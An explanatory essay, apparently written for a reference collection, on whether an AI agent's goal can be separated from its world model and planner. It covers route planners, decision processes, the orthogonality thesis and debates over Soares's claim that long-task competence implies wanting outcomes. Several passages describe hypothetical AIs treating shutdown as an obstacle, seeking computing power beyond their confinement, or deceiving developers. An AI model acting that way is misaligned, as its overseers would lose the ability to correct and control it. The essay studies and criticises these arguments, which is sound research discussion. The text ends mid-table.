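# Separating an AI agent's goal from its ability to model and plan

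## What a goal, a world model and a planner are

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Textbooks describe it as having three parts. The world model predicts what happens, including what would follow from a given action. The goal is whatever in the agent determines which outcomes it acts to bring about. The planner uses the world model to find actions likely to achieve the goal.

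The division matters for AI safety because a good world model and planner make a system useful, but also make it dangerous if its goal is bad. If developers could train the world model and planner without fixing a goal, they could choose the goal later, correct it, or do without one. But nobody builds a modern AI system from three separate parts. Training adjusts one large set of numbers until the whole system performs well, and researchers disagree about whether the result has a goal that can be separated from its world model and planner.

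### A route finder

All three parts are easy to see in a car's navigation program. Its world model is a map of junctions, the roads between them, and a travel time for each road. Its goal is a destination, and its planner is a search procedure. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) defines the underlying problem by its inputs, which are a network, a starting point and a target.

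The standard planner is Dijkstra's algorithm. It gives the starting point a distance of zero and every other junction a distance of infinity. At each step it takes the unprocessed junction with the smallest distance so far, follows every road out of it, and lowers a neighbour's distance if the new route is shorter. When it takes the destination, that distance is final and the search stops. A variant called A* adds to each junction's distance a lower bound on the distance still to go, which directs the search toward the destination. Both algorithms take the destination as an input, so if a driver types in a different town, the same code runs on the same map.

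The goal includes the driver's preferences about the route as well as the destination. Some drivers want the fastest route and others want to avoid tolls. A road's travel time and toll are facts about the world, but how much the driver cares about each is part of the goal. Farhan and Koehler (2026), in *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing*, describe planners that keep these separate. A slow preparatory stage uses only the layout of the roads, a quicker stage adapts the result to a cost measure such as time or fuel, and the planner takes the start and destination last. According to *Nearest-Neighbor Queries in Customizable Contraction Hierarchies and Applications* (2021), industry uses both leading designs of this type.

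Keeping the parts separate makes answers slower. Older methods precompute shortcuts for one fixed metric and answer within milliseconds or microseconds, but a new metric requires rebuilding the whole index. Customisable methods adapt quickly to a new metric but take longer to answer. Farhan and Koehler's work aims to narrow that gap and speeds up route computation by a factor of up to 15, so the slowdown depends partly on engineering.

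In the extreme case, an agent has no separate goal, world model or planner. Bast and colleagues describe databases that store, for each junction, the first road of the shortest path to every other junction. The entries for a single destination, such as the airport, amount to a set of signposts with one arrow at each junction. A car that follows the arrows reaches the airport from anywhere on the map, yet the signposts contain no map, no search and no destination entry that could be replaced. They are a policy, meaning a rule that gives an agent's action in each situation. Somebody used a map, a planner and a goal to compute the arrows, and would have to compute them again to send cars to the harbour instead.

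### The formal decision problem

The usual mathematical version of this is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, writes it as $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states the environment can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s, a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. For the route finder, states are junctions, actions are the roads leading out of them, and the reward for a road is minus the minutes it takes.

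A policy $\pi$ assigns actions to states. Its value is the total discounted reward that it can expect to collect from a given start:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_t \sim \pi\right]$$

The best policy picks, in every state, the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later value, where $v^*$ is the value under the best policy itself:

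$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v^*(s') \right]$$

In this line, a world model estimates $P$, the reward function $R$ specifies the goal, and the planner does the maximisation. Suppose an agent can reach the airport by a motorway that takes 20 minutes and has a toll of 6 euros, or by an old road that takes 35 minutes and has no toll. With the same $P$, the planner picks the motorway if $R$ is minus the minutes and the old road if $R$ is minus the euros.

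The reward has its own symbol partly by convention. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, starts from a single function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that gives the joint probability of the next state and the reward. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits this function into one part for rewards and one for states, assuming that the reward and next state are independent given the current state and action. The split keeps everything an agent needs to maximise expected reward, because $R(s,a)$ can be calculated by averaging the reward over the joint function.

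A more serious problem is that $R$ differs from a goal in the sense defined above. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, "because it defines the task facing the agent". $R$ specifies what the designer asks for, and the agent may contain nothing that corresponds to it. The signposts to the airport, for example, are a perfect solution to a reward function, but nothing in them represents that function.

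$R$ also cannot express every goal. Sutton and Barto state the "reward hypothesis", that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as one of several languages for goals, and recounts a proof that no reward function depending only on the present state can express every division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For example, suppose a driver passes two toll gates and may use the left lane at both or the right lane at both, but must not mix them. Rewards add up along the way, so left-left and right-right together have the same total reward as left-right and right-left together. No reward function can therefore score both permitted policies higher than both forbidden ones, unless the state also records which lane the driver used before.

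### Prediction error and reward as training signals

A learning agent starts with neither an accurate $P$ nor a good $\pi$, and two kinds of feedback improve them. The first is prediction error, the gap between what a system expected and what happened. Training adjusts the model to give the observed next state a higher probability. The usual measure of error is $-\log \hat{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where the hat marks a learned estimate. If the map lists a road at 12 minutes and the drive took 15, the map's estimate goes up. The correction is the same whether the driver was heading for the airport or fleeing a burglary. Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, uses only prediction error.

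Reward is a number that an agent receives after an action, and training makes actions more likely when more reward followed them. The number doesn't record what happened or why. In model-free learning, reward shapes the policy directly, and the agent never builds a separate model of its environment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of trial and error. In model-based learning, experience improves both a model and a policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a loop in which real interaction trains the model, planning or imagined practice inside the model improves the policy, and the agent uses the improved policy to collect more experience.

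As a first approximation, prediction error shapes the world model and reward shapes the policy. But a learned model usually includes an estimate of the reward function, $\hat{R}$, which training fits by prediction error like any other quantity. The planner uses this estimate to choose actions, so prediction error also shapes the policy. Reward, in turn, can determine what is worth modelling. According to the same textbook, a useful model needs to capture only what matters for decisions, not every detail of the environment. Abel and Ho give the example of a driver who knows all the bike paths in town but leaves them out when planning a route by car, because they can't affect the route. A map without bike paths would work just as well for this driver but poorly for a cyclist.

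### Separation in a description, in a design and in a trained network

The claim that an agent's goal is separable from its abilities can mean any of three things, and people often mistakenly treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that an observer can describe what a system does by naming a goal and a set of beliefs. This works even for the signposts, which "direct cars to the airport". *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) compares two tic-tac-toe players. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks its move up in a giant table. They play identically, and an observer can predict both by assuming "it is trying to win". If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching player is still optimal, but the table loses to almost anyone. Abel and Ho explain that psychologists run a similar test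 on animals. The experimenter moves the water in a maze, and if the rat soon stops running to the old place, that counts as evidence of a goal and not merely a habit.

When engineers build a system that keeps the goal separate, anyone can check the separation in the code. The route finder, for example, takes its destination as an argument. But if one component is a trained network, reading the code doesn't show what it has learned. It may contain information about the goal that the interface was supposed to keep out, just as a learned map without bike paths partly reflects the driver's purpose.

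A trained network has a separable goal if an identifiable part of it functions as a goal, and changing that part makes the system pursue a different outcome while leaving its abilities intact. Redirecting a planner in this way is called retargeting. Engineers don't build this separation into the network. A single training process adjusts all the parameters together, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether they form separable parts. Neither the separate $R$ in the equations nor a network's skill at a game shows whether they do.

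### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known statement about goals and abilities is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom proposes that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", or in this report's terms, a world model and a planner. His reason is that a search for good plans can serve any goal, as the route finder illustrates. He allows exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

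Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, supports the claim with a thought experiment. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out which policies yield many paperclips. This is a factual question, so an agent could answer it and act on the answer without being paid. The strong version of the thesis adds that such an agent need be no more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires.

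All of this concerns which agents are possible. As Arbital states it, the thesis is that at least one suitable agent exists among all possible designs, and it does not cover every architecture or every way of constructing agents. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong likewise defends only the claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal "can exist". Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be hard in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

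*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis, arguing that evolved intelligence is full of values from the start because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may well be right about organisms, but it describes what one process produced, while the thesis is only about what is possible. The objection has more force against anyone who reads the thesis as a forecast. The possibility of a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't tell us whether a given training method would produce one, or whether its goal could then be cleanly separated from its ability to model and plan.

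Bostrom's companion thesis, instrumental convergence, is that certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so capable agents with very different goals will probably pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim as applied to power but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals.

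### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

Instrumental convergence applies to systems that pursue outcomes. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about particular outcomes. For example, if a road to the airport is closed, a car that only follows signposts stops at the barrier. A car that also has a rule for blocked roads, such as taking the next right, will sometimes get through. A car with a route finder that uses live traffic data can get past nearly any closure. Some writers say that a system this goal-directed "wants" its outcome, by which they mean only that it behaves this way, whatever goes on inside it.

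Shah takes this graded view in the discussion below *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a short essay on whether goal-directed behaviour is simply behaviour that uses a world model. He doubts that it is. A program that escapes mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall has no model of the maze, but it still seems somewhat goal-directed to him, as do powerful game-playing systems trained without a model. He reports that other researchers expect something closer to a threshold, because they think intelligence and generalisation require an internal process resembling search. If they are right, a capable system is more likely to contain a distinct planner, and retargeting it is more likely to work. On the graded view, a system may persistently pursue an outcome without having an identifiable part that represents its goal.

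The main question is whether training can produce a world model and a planner that are competent across a wide range of tasks without also building a fixed goal into the system. Training would leave the goal unfixed if the system pursued no outcome of its own, or if users could give it a goal and later replace that goal without retraining the system or weakening its abilities.

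## The argument that selecting for capability selects for wanting outcomes

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) that a system can't become good at long, difficult projects without also coming to pursue outcomes. He was responding to people who were reassured that the language models of the time showed little sign of wanting anything. Those models were also bad at long projects such as novel large-scale engineering, and Soares claims that these two observations are "more-or-less the same fact".

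He uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, to mean bringing about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

According to this argument, some tasks can be specified only by their outcome and involve obstacles nobody can foresee. A system that succeeds at them must keep returning to the same target after each obstacle, so training that rewards success will select systems that do this. Soares calls the point almost tautological and covers it in a few paragraphs. Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett develop it at length in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares restate it for general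 readers in the online resources to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Tasks that only an outcome can specify

Gillen and Barnett restrict their argument to what they call hard tasks. A hard task has a search space so large that only a tiny share of possible action sequences succeed. People have to specify the task by its outcome because they don't know which actions will produce it. The task also involves many different kinds of problem, including some that the AI's training never covered. Being difficult for people isn't enough to make a task hard in this sense. Gillen and Barnett's examples are curing cancer, the Manhattan Project and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

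Baking a cake from exact instructions is less outcome-oriented than baking one with no recipe. Curing cancer is like baking with no recipe, because we know a treatment must remove all the cancer cells and leave the patient otherwise unharmed, but nobody can list the steps.

Gillen and Barnett also define what it is for a goal to concern only outcomes. Let $A$ be the agent's early actions, $S$ a short stretch of later states of the world, and $G$ whether the agent achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

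$$P(G \mid S, A) = P(G \mid S)$$

With an outcome goal, once we know the later state, the actions tell us nothing more about success. Being at the airport at noon is an outcome goal, because success depends only on where the car is at noon. Keeping to the speed limit is a constraint, because once we know how the driver drove, the car's final position tells us nothing more about whether the driver obeyed the limit. Most real goals combine the two, as when a driver wants to reach the airport by noon without speeding.

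The definition works only because $S$ is a short stretch of later states. If $S$ could contain a record of the entire drive, "arrive having never sped" would be a fact about the later state, and any rule would qualify as an outcome.

In their view, constraints shape a capable system's behaviour, but the system solves problems mostly by pursuing outcomes. A rule excludes some options without helping to find a good one. Simple rules are also easy to get around. An AI forbidden to make false statements can still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. A rule against this would have to refer to a result, such as whether the listener's beliefs became less accurate, which would make it partly an outcome goal.

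### Obstacles that nobody can foresee

Suppose a project raises twenty obstacles, and a system must recover from all of them to finish. If it recovers from each with probability $r$, independently, it finishes with probability $r^{20}$, which is about 12% at $r = 0.9$ and about 82% at $r = 0.99$. Recovery here means finding another way to the same target, so a system that gets past an obstacle but then pursues a different target has also failed. Soares makes the same point about planners that drift from their target after each setback.

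The calculation also assumes that nobody helps the system. If a supervisor rescued half the failures, a system with $r = 0.9$ would perform like one with $r = 0.95$ and finish about 36% of its projects. The arithmetic shows that something has to persist. This could be the model, the program that calls it, the people in charge, or all of them together.

Gillen and Barnett think a system couldn't avoid this by relying on responses prepared in advance, like the signposts to the airport. Working out a strategy for every possible obstacle would take a huge amount of computation, far more than solving only the obstacles that turn up. If each of twenty obstacles can take ten forms, a system that waits solves twenty problems. A complete plan made in advance has to cover 200 if the obstacles are unrelated, and $10^{20}$ sequences if the right response to each depends on everything before it. Research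 is closer to the second case, since one experiment's result determines which experiment is worth doing next. Prepared responses also don't cover types of obstacle that the system's makers never imagined, whereas a system that stores the outcome can at least try to work out a new route to it.

Neither essay claims that such a system pursues its target perfectly. A walking robot that recovers from a poke but fails to get up after a fall is still somewhat goal-directed. Gillen and Barnett write that people often give up, yet are consequentialist enough to have reshaped the world. They claim that an AI capable of hard tasks must be consequentialist enough to do them.

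Yudkowsky and Soares are less certain about which tasks require persistence. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, one of the book's online pages, they say a few simple drug discoveries might cure Alzheimer's disease, so an AI with good intuitions about drugs might find a cure without much persistence. They think cancer is more likely to need a persistent, strategic system, and ageing more likely still. They're also "quite skeptical" that a mind with no tenacity could match what humanity as a whole has achieved in science and engineering. They note that persistent individuals and institutions drive the large projects, even though individual people do give up.

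### What training on success selects

The argument so far applies to training because developers adjust a system according to how well it does. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, another of the book's pages, gives a small example. A language model may predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word. After training that penalised swearing, the model will often steer the joke to a different punchline. Its output is then no longer a pure prediction, because the results of past outputs have shaped it.

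Training favours persistence more strongly when tasks are longer. On a task with one obstacle, a system that recovers from an obstacle 99% of the time succeeds 1.1 times as often as one that recovers 90% of the time. With twenty obstacles, it succeeds almost seven times as often. Training that scores only the final result of long tasks therefore selects strongly for persistence, while training on short answers hardly selects for it. This follows from the arithmetic alone, so it holds for any selection process that can find the more persistent system.

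Selection can also produce planning gradually. *The Road to Wanting*, from the same online resources, starts with a thermostat, which holds a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit but learns nothing. If its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater forever. The essay then describes a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre observed. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow and inspects the burrow before taking the cricket inside. Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, and she dragged it back and inspected again, forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped inspecting after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a little flexibility is useful long before an animal can fully plan, so natural selection could build planning in small steps.

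They draw the same contrast between two drivers. One has memorised a list of turns, and the other has learned a street map and can plot routes between new places. The second driver copes with far more but has no fixed destination, which limits what the example can prove. Pressure to overcome obstacles favours a good map and planner, and keeping a target steady for the length of a trip, but it doesn't yet favour having the same target on every trip.

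### Wanting something other than the training target

Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the wants that help a system hit a training target need not be wants for that target. His example is human evolution, where natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of a person's genes through their own children and those of relatives. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them. In their environment these wants led to high fitness, so aliens watching them might have concluded that they were trying to maximise it. People later invented birth control, which let them pursue what they wanted while having fewer children. Soares expects an AI's wants to be similar, "a tangled web of correlates" of what its programmers intended.

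If he's right, developers may notice the mistake only after they have built a system that is excellent at getting around obstacles. An attempt to shut it down would then be one more obstacle. The argument that such a system is dangerous depends on it both being persistent and wanting the wrong thing. Persistence is useful in a system that wants the right thing, and a system that wants the wrong thing does little harm if it isn't persistent.

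Part of the second claim holds without the appeal to evolution. Training data usually fit more than one target. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the book's resources, observes that human approval doesn't distinguish an AI that aims to be helpful from one that aims to make people say it is. Both would earn the same reward wherever the two aims lead to the same behavior, so the reward can't determine which aim training produces.

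The evolution analogy is meant to show how far the result of selection can stray from what was selected for, and critics have challenged it on several grounds. The essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to dog breeding. Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score. Developers choose the examples and the rewards, as breeders choose which dogs to keep and where they live, whereas nobody made such choices in natural selection. The record of breeding looks better than that of evolution, since dogs have lower baseline levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Gradient descent is also more precise than breeding, because it adjusts every parameter on every example and doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation.

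The same essay points out that evolution couldn't have made people want genetic fitness directly, because no genome contains the concept, whereas a language model can explain quite well what its developers want. The essay concedes that understanding what they want doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it, and that a superintelligent dog might fill the world with ideal owners and have no use for actual people.

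*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and was never a target that people could have missed. People still have roughly the drives that selection gave them. This corrects some imprecise wording but leaves Soares's example mostly intact, because he claimed that the same drives led to different outcomes once people had new technology.

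In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope objects that most of evolution's optimisation went into learning within each lifetime, and that this learning was lost when the learner died. Once people could pass on substantial knowledge, their abilities grew suddenly. AI developers don't discard what a model has learned, so they shouldn't expect the same jump. This objection is mainly about sudden gains in ability. It weakens the prediction that an AI will abruptly outgrow the conditions in which its behaviour looked good, but it doesn't settle what the AI wants.

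The philosopher Will MacAskill adds that developers can test a model in many environments, look inside it, and train against any desire for power. Defenders of the book reply that the analogy to evolution concerns what a single round of training produces, not the whole development process. The book gives separate reasons for doubting that developers will catch the errors, including that some may appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. This reply describes the book's structure fairly, but it makes the argument depend mostly on those other reasons rather than on evolution.

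Human evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce agents that persistently pursue others. But it is a single case, under conditions that differ from AI training, so we can't infer from it how likely that is. Evolution also differs from training in a way that affects whether a goal can stay replaceable. Natural selection applied the same measure to every human ancestor, so a fixed set of drives worked well. Developers reward a language model for following many different instructions, so a model that pursued the same outcome whatever the instruction would score badly. A model that scores well could still have a constant want behind its behaviour, such as a want for approval, but its immediate targets have to change with the request.

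### Good answers for any goal

The most important objection in the discussion of Soares's essay came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who argued that a system may be good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X at all. One test is to ask it the same question about Y. If it answers equally well, it probably has a general ability to work out which actions lead to which results, and wants neither X nor Y. The route finder is like this, since it serves any destination equally well.

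Soares had already answered a similar suggestion by arguing that the world is too large and chaotic for a single reply to contain the whole plan. A biologist can't write down in advance how to respond to every possible experimental result, because the right response is often to rethink the subject. Even in chess, no program could list its moves before the game begins. An advisory system would therefore have to return a plan that includes continuing to run a reasoner, or else receive new observations and keep issuing actions. In both cases, he argued, the goals that matter are those of whatever does the continuous reasoning.

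But a user could ask the question again after every surprise. Each time, the system would look for the action that best serves X in the new situation, without needing to care about X between requests. The target persists through the project as a line of text that a person wrote and can edit. Many AI agents work roughly this way. A scaffold, which is ordinary code that repeatedly calls a model and turns its outputs into actions, stores the objective and passes it to the model each time.

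Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for AI forecasting, replied that an agent that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but would still want things. Soares claimed only that ability on long tasks goes with wanting, not that the wanting is hidden or uncontrollable. Christiano accepted that "wanting" can be defined this way, but objected to then concluding that an AI that wants something will resist tests and corrections. That conclusion requires wants that people can't see or change by writing a different prompt.

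Christiano is right on this point. The persistence argument supports only the weak sense of wanting, but the conclusion about danger relies on the strong sense. The argument needs another premise to connect the two, and Soares's second claim is the only one in the essay that could do so.

Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, compared a scaffolded model to an employee who never thinks past the week but whose manager has longer plans, so the company can still pursue a goal over years. A critic answered that employees do want to satisfy their bosses, and that companies work because of it. The comparison therefore suggests a system with a modest want of its own. Greenblatt thought his position would fail if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning, rather than from imitating people or from code that engineers understand, because there would then be less reason to think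 that its wants came only from the prompt. Kokotajlo agreed that heavy reinforcement learning would make agents less transparent and controllable. Experiments are needed to tell whether it has done so in current models.

Christiano argued instead that a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of situations is likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes along with it. He expected this tendency to grow with general competence and saw no special role for long tasks. His account explains better than Soares's why a want might stay the same from one instruction to the next, because all the training tasks have reward in common. It also implies that keeping tasks short wouldn't remove the problem.

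Participants in the thread did not agree on a test of the argument. One gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI systems would write novels that blind raters judged to match typical bookstore novels. If that happened, he gave an 85% chance that systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it, but he couldn't define tool-like in a way he expected Soares to accept. Another participant replied that nobody yet understood the difference between tools and agents well enough to measure it. The lack of a test counts against the argument as a forecast, because if success on a long task is itself proof of wanting, no successful system could be a counterexample.

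### Design tasks and tasks full of surprises

The premise about obstacles fits some kinds of work better than others. Running a company means reacting to events for years. Another participant in the discussion suggested that designing a rocket may be different. An AI could take a specification and return a design in a single step, much as a language model answers a question. Engineers would build a prototype, see what the specification had left out, and write a better specification. Because the engineers would handle the surprises, the AI would only have to solve the problem as specified. Some designs might fool the engineers into thinking they had what they wanted, but nothing in this process would strongly favor such designs.

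According to that participant, Yudkowsky thinks superhuman engineering is unlikely to come in a single step. Engineers try an idea, see how it fails, and try another. They may do this in their heads, but they are still pursuing a fixed target through repeated setbacks, as in any long project. The participant found this less convincing as language models improved, because a large enough network might do by trained intuition what people can only do by deliberate trial and error.

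Even if Yudkowsky is right about the process, its target is narrower than outcomes in general. A designer who revises a drawing twenty times is trying to meet a fixed specification, and the obstacles are things like stress and weight. Overcoming them never requires influencing what anyone does after the drawing is finished. This persistence could still spread to other obstacles, and Soares expects it would, but that is an additional claim about how a trained skill generalises, and the need for persistence in design doesn't establish it.

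### Coherence theorems

Some writers have tried to reach a similar conclusion from mathematics, without mentioning obstacles. Consider an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it starts with B, it will pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with B again and less money. Coherence theorems show that agents with consistent enough preferences act as if they maximised the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the book's resources, Yudkowsky and Soares take the best-known of these, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, to mean roughly that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by beliefs and a utility function.

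Rohin Shah, who proposed the comparison of tic-tac-toe players, argued that these theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour. Take any deterministic policy $\pi$, however pointless, and let $h$ be a complete history of what happened. Define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ always gets a utility of 1, the highest possible. So every such policy maximises the expected value of some utility function, including the policy of a car that follows signposts and stops forever at the first closed road. If every behaviour counts as maximising utility, we can't use the fact that an AI maximises utility to determine whether it pursues outcomes.

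The theorems rule out any behaviour only if the utility function has to concern a limited set of things, such as the later states in Gillen and Barnett's definition. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own example, a fox jumps for some grapes, fails, declares them sour, and later refuses to pay a rabbit a trifle to fetch them. They call this inefficient, since the fox has either wasted its energy or missed out on cheap grapes. In a footnote they specify that no "simple, time-independent" utility function represents its behaviour, but a more complicated one would. Their argument therefore depends on assuming that a capable AI will have simple preferences about the state of the world, which is close to the conclusion they want.

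One reply to Shah is that an AI only has to be partly goal-directed at the start. The goal-directed part would tend to remove behaviour that got in its way, leaving a system that pursued its goal consistently. Critics of this reply pointed to chess programs, which are superhuman and inventive at chess but have never been seen to shut down other programs to free up memory. Defenders of the reply answered that this isn't a fair test, because a chess program has no representation of anything outside chess. Chess programs do show, however, that very strong pursuit of an outcome can stay inside the domain the designers chose.

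*Early stage goal-directedness*, a defence of the book's argument, addresses the related doubt that a system good at pursuing many goals may never acquire a unified goal of its own. It describes two stages in the development of Sable, a fictional AI from the book. At first Sable has only trained habits, including staying in confinement and trying new strategies when old ones fail. These two habits conflict on a very hard problem, where more computing power from outside its confinement would help. If its training was imperfect, Sable may try to get that power. Later, with more resources and time to reflect, Sable notices that its goals conflict and starts to reconcile them, because the conflict wastes effort.

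The first stage is a reasonable worry, and it needs no goal beyond the task people assigned. The second is more speculative. A critic of the essay observed that imitating people, rewarding good steps and rewarding good results would all seem to favour settling conflicts by sensible, well-tested rules. The essay's author replied that the surprising element at this stage is the means, not the ends, and had assumed that the ends would diverge from what people want. That brings the argument back to Soares's second claim.

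### Three ways out

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, reviewed Soares's essay and accepted its main point, though he didn't think it was new. When an investor complains that AI can't yet run a company and a worried observer is relieved that it doesn't pursue long-term goals, they are describing the same limitation. Removing it would satisfy the investor but give the observer more reason to worry. Byrnes denied that this proves disaster will follow, because there are in principle at least three ways to avoid it.

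An AI could want to finish its project and also want to act with integrity and be helpful. People often have both kinds of want, and they can act on the second when the two conflict. Gillen and Barnett don't rule this out, but they doubt that training would produce the right constraints, because an AI that searches creatively for ways to reach its target will tend to find gaps in them. This objection is strong against simple prohibitions but weaker against an AI that cares about honesty for its own sake, since that AI has no reason to look for a gap.

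A want could also have built-in limits, so that the AI pursues a long project without ever concluding that it should deceive its developers. Byrnes thinks the idea is sound but doubts the best-known practical version, in which people reward steps that look good to them and ignore the final result. Soares's second claim applies here too, since behaviour in training may not show whether the AI has these limits.

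Finally, people could decline to build AIs that carry out long projects autonomously. They could keep a person involved in decisions, or build systems that only answer questions or predict. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that such systems will be less capable and less economically valuable than agents that act and learn for themselves, so competition will favour the agents. This suggests that people may not stick to the restricted systems, but it gives no reason to think those systems would be unsafe.

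### Which tasks the premises cover

The premises hold to different degrees for different tasks.

| Task | Must people specify it by its outcome? | Are the obstacles unforeseeable? | What has to hold the target steady? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a known route | No, a list of turns is enough | Rarely | Nothing, if the roads stay open |
| Playing chess | Yes | Yes, but the rules limit them | The program, for one game |
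| Designing a part to a specification | Yes | Partly, and engineers can handle many of them | The written specification |
| Curing Alzheimer's disease | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Research on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | The whole system of people, code and models, for years |

For the last row, the argument is convincing up to the claim that something must pursue the outcome persistently. Whether the trained model does this depends on how much of the work people hand over to it. If developers then train the model on the final results of such projects, they will select strongly for persistence in the model.

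No row requires the target to stay the same from one task to the next. A model could pursue a cancer treatment with complete determination for three years and then, on request, pursue a better battery with equal determination. The argument that a goal would persist across tasks rests on Soares's second claim and Christiano's point about reward. Both concern what training tends to produce, not what difficult tasks require.

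## What competent behaviour reveals about an agent's model and its goal

An agent that can achieve many different goals must know a lot about how its actions change the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this intuition. If an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can work out the probabilities that govern its environment. The agent's policy must therefore contain that information, however the agent was built or trained.

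If the theorem applies to agents trained without an explicit model, they have learned a model anyway. This would count against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal representation of it. Such agents have since learned a wide range of tasks, which seemed to support his view.

### What the theorem assumes

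The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ never change. The agent observes the state fully. Its policy takes a goal and the history so far as inputs, and always picks the same action for the same inputs.

The simplest goals require the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal combines several of these in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of steps. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

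Competence means coming close to the best possible success rate. For every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, the agent's policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$\Pr(\psi \mid \pi, s_0) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} \Pr(\psi \mid \pi', s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $\delta$ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The condition concerns only performance. It doesn't require the agent to have consistent preferences or to reason in any particular way.

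Under these assumptions, for $n > 1$, the policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound tightens as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have an accurate model if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals.

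### Recovering a probability from bets

Suppose an agent controls a car that is trying to board a ferry, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7. A tester gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can signal left and then succeed in at most $r$ of ten attempts, or signal right and then succeed in more than $r$ of ten. After each attempt it must eventually return to the quay and try again. Each attempt adds two steps to the sequence and the opening signal adds one, so the goal has depth 21.

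The agent can't change the odds of boarding, so it does best by choosing the bet it is more likely to win and then making the ten attempts. Its first action shows which bet it chose, so the tester doesn't need to watch the rest.

| $r$ | Probability of at most $r$ successes | Probability of more than $r$ | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
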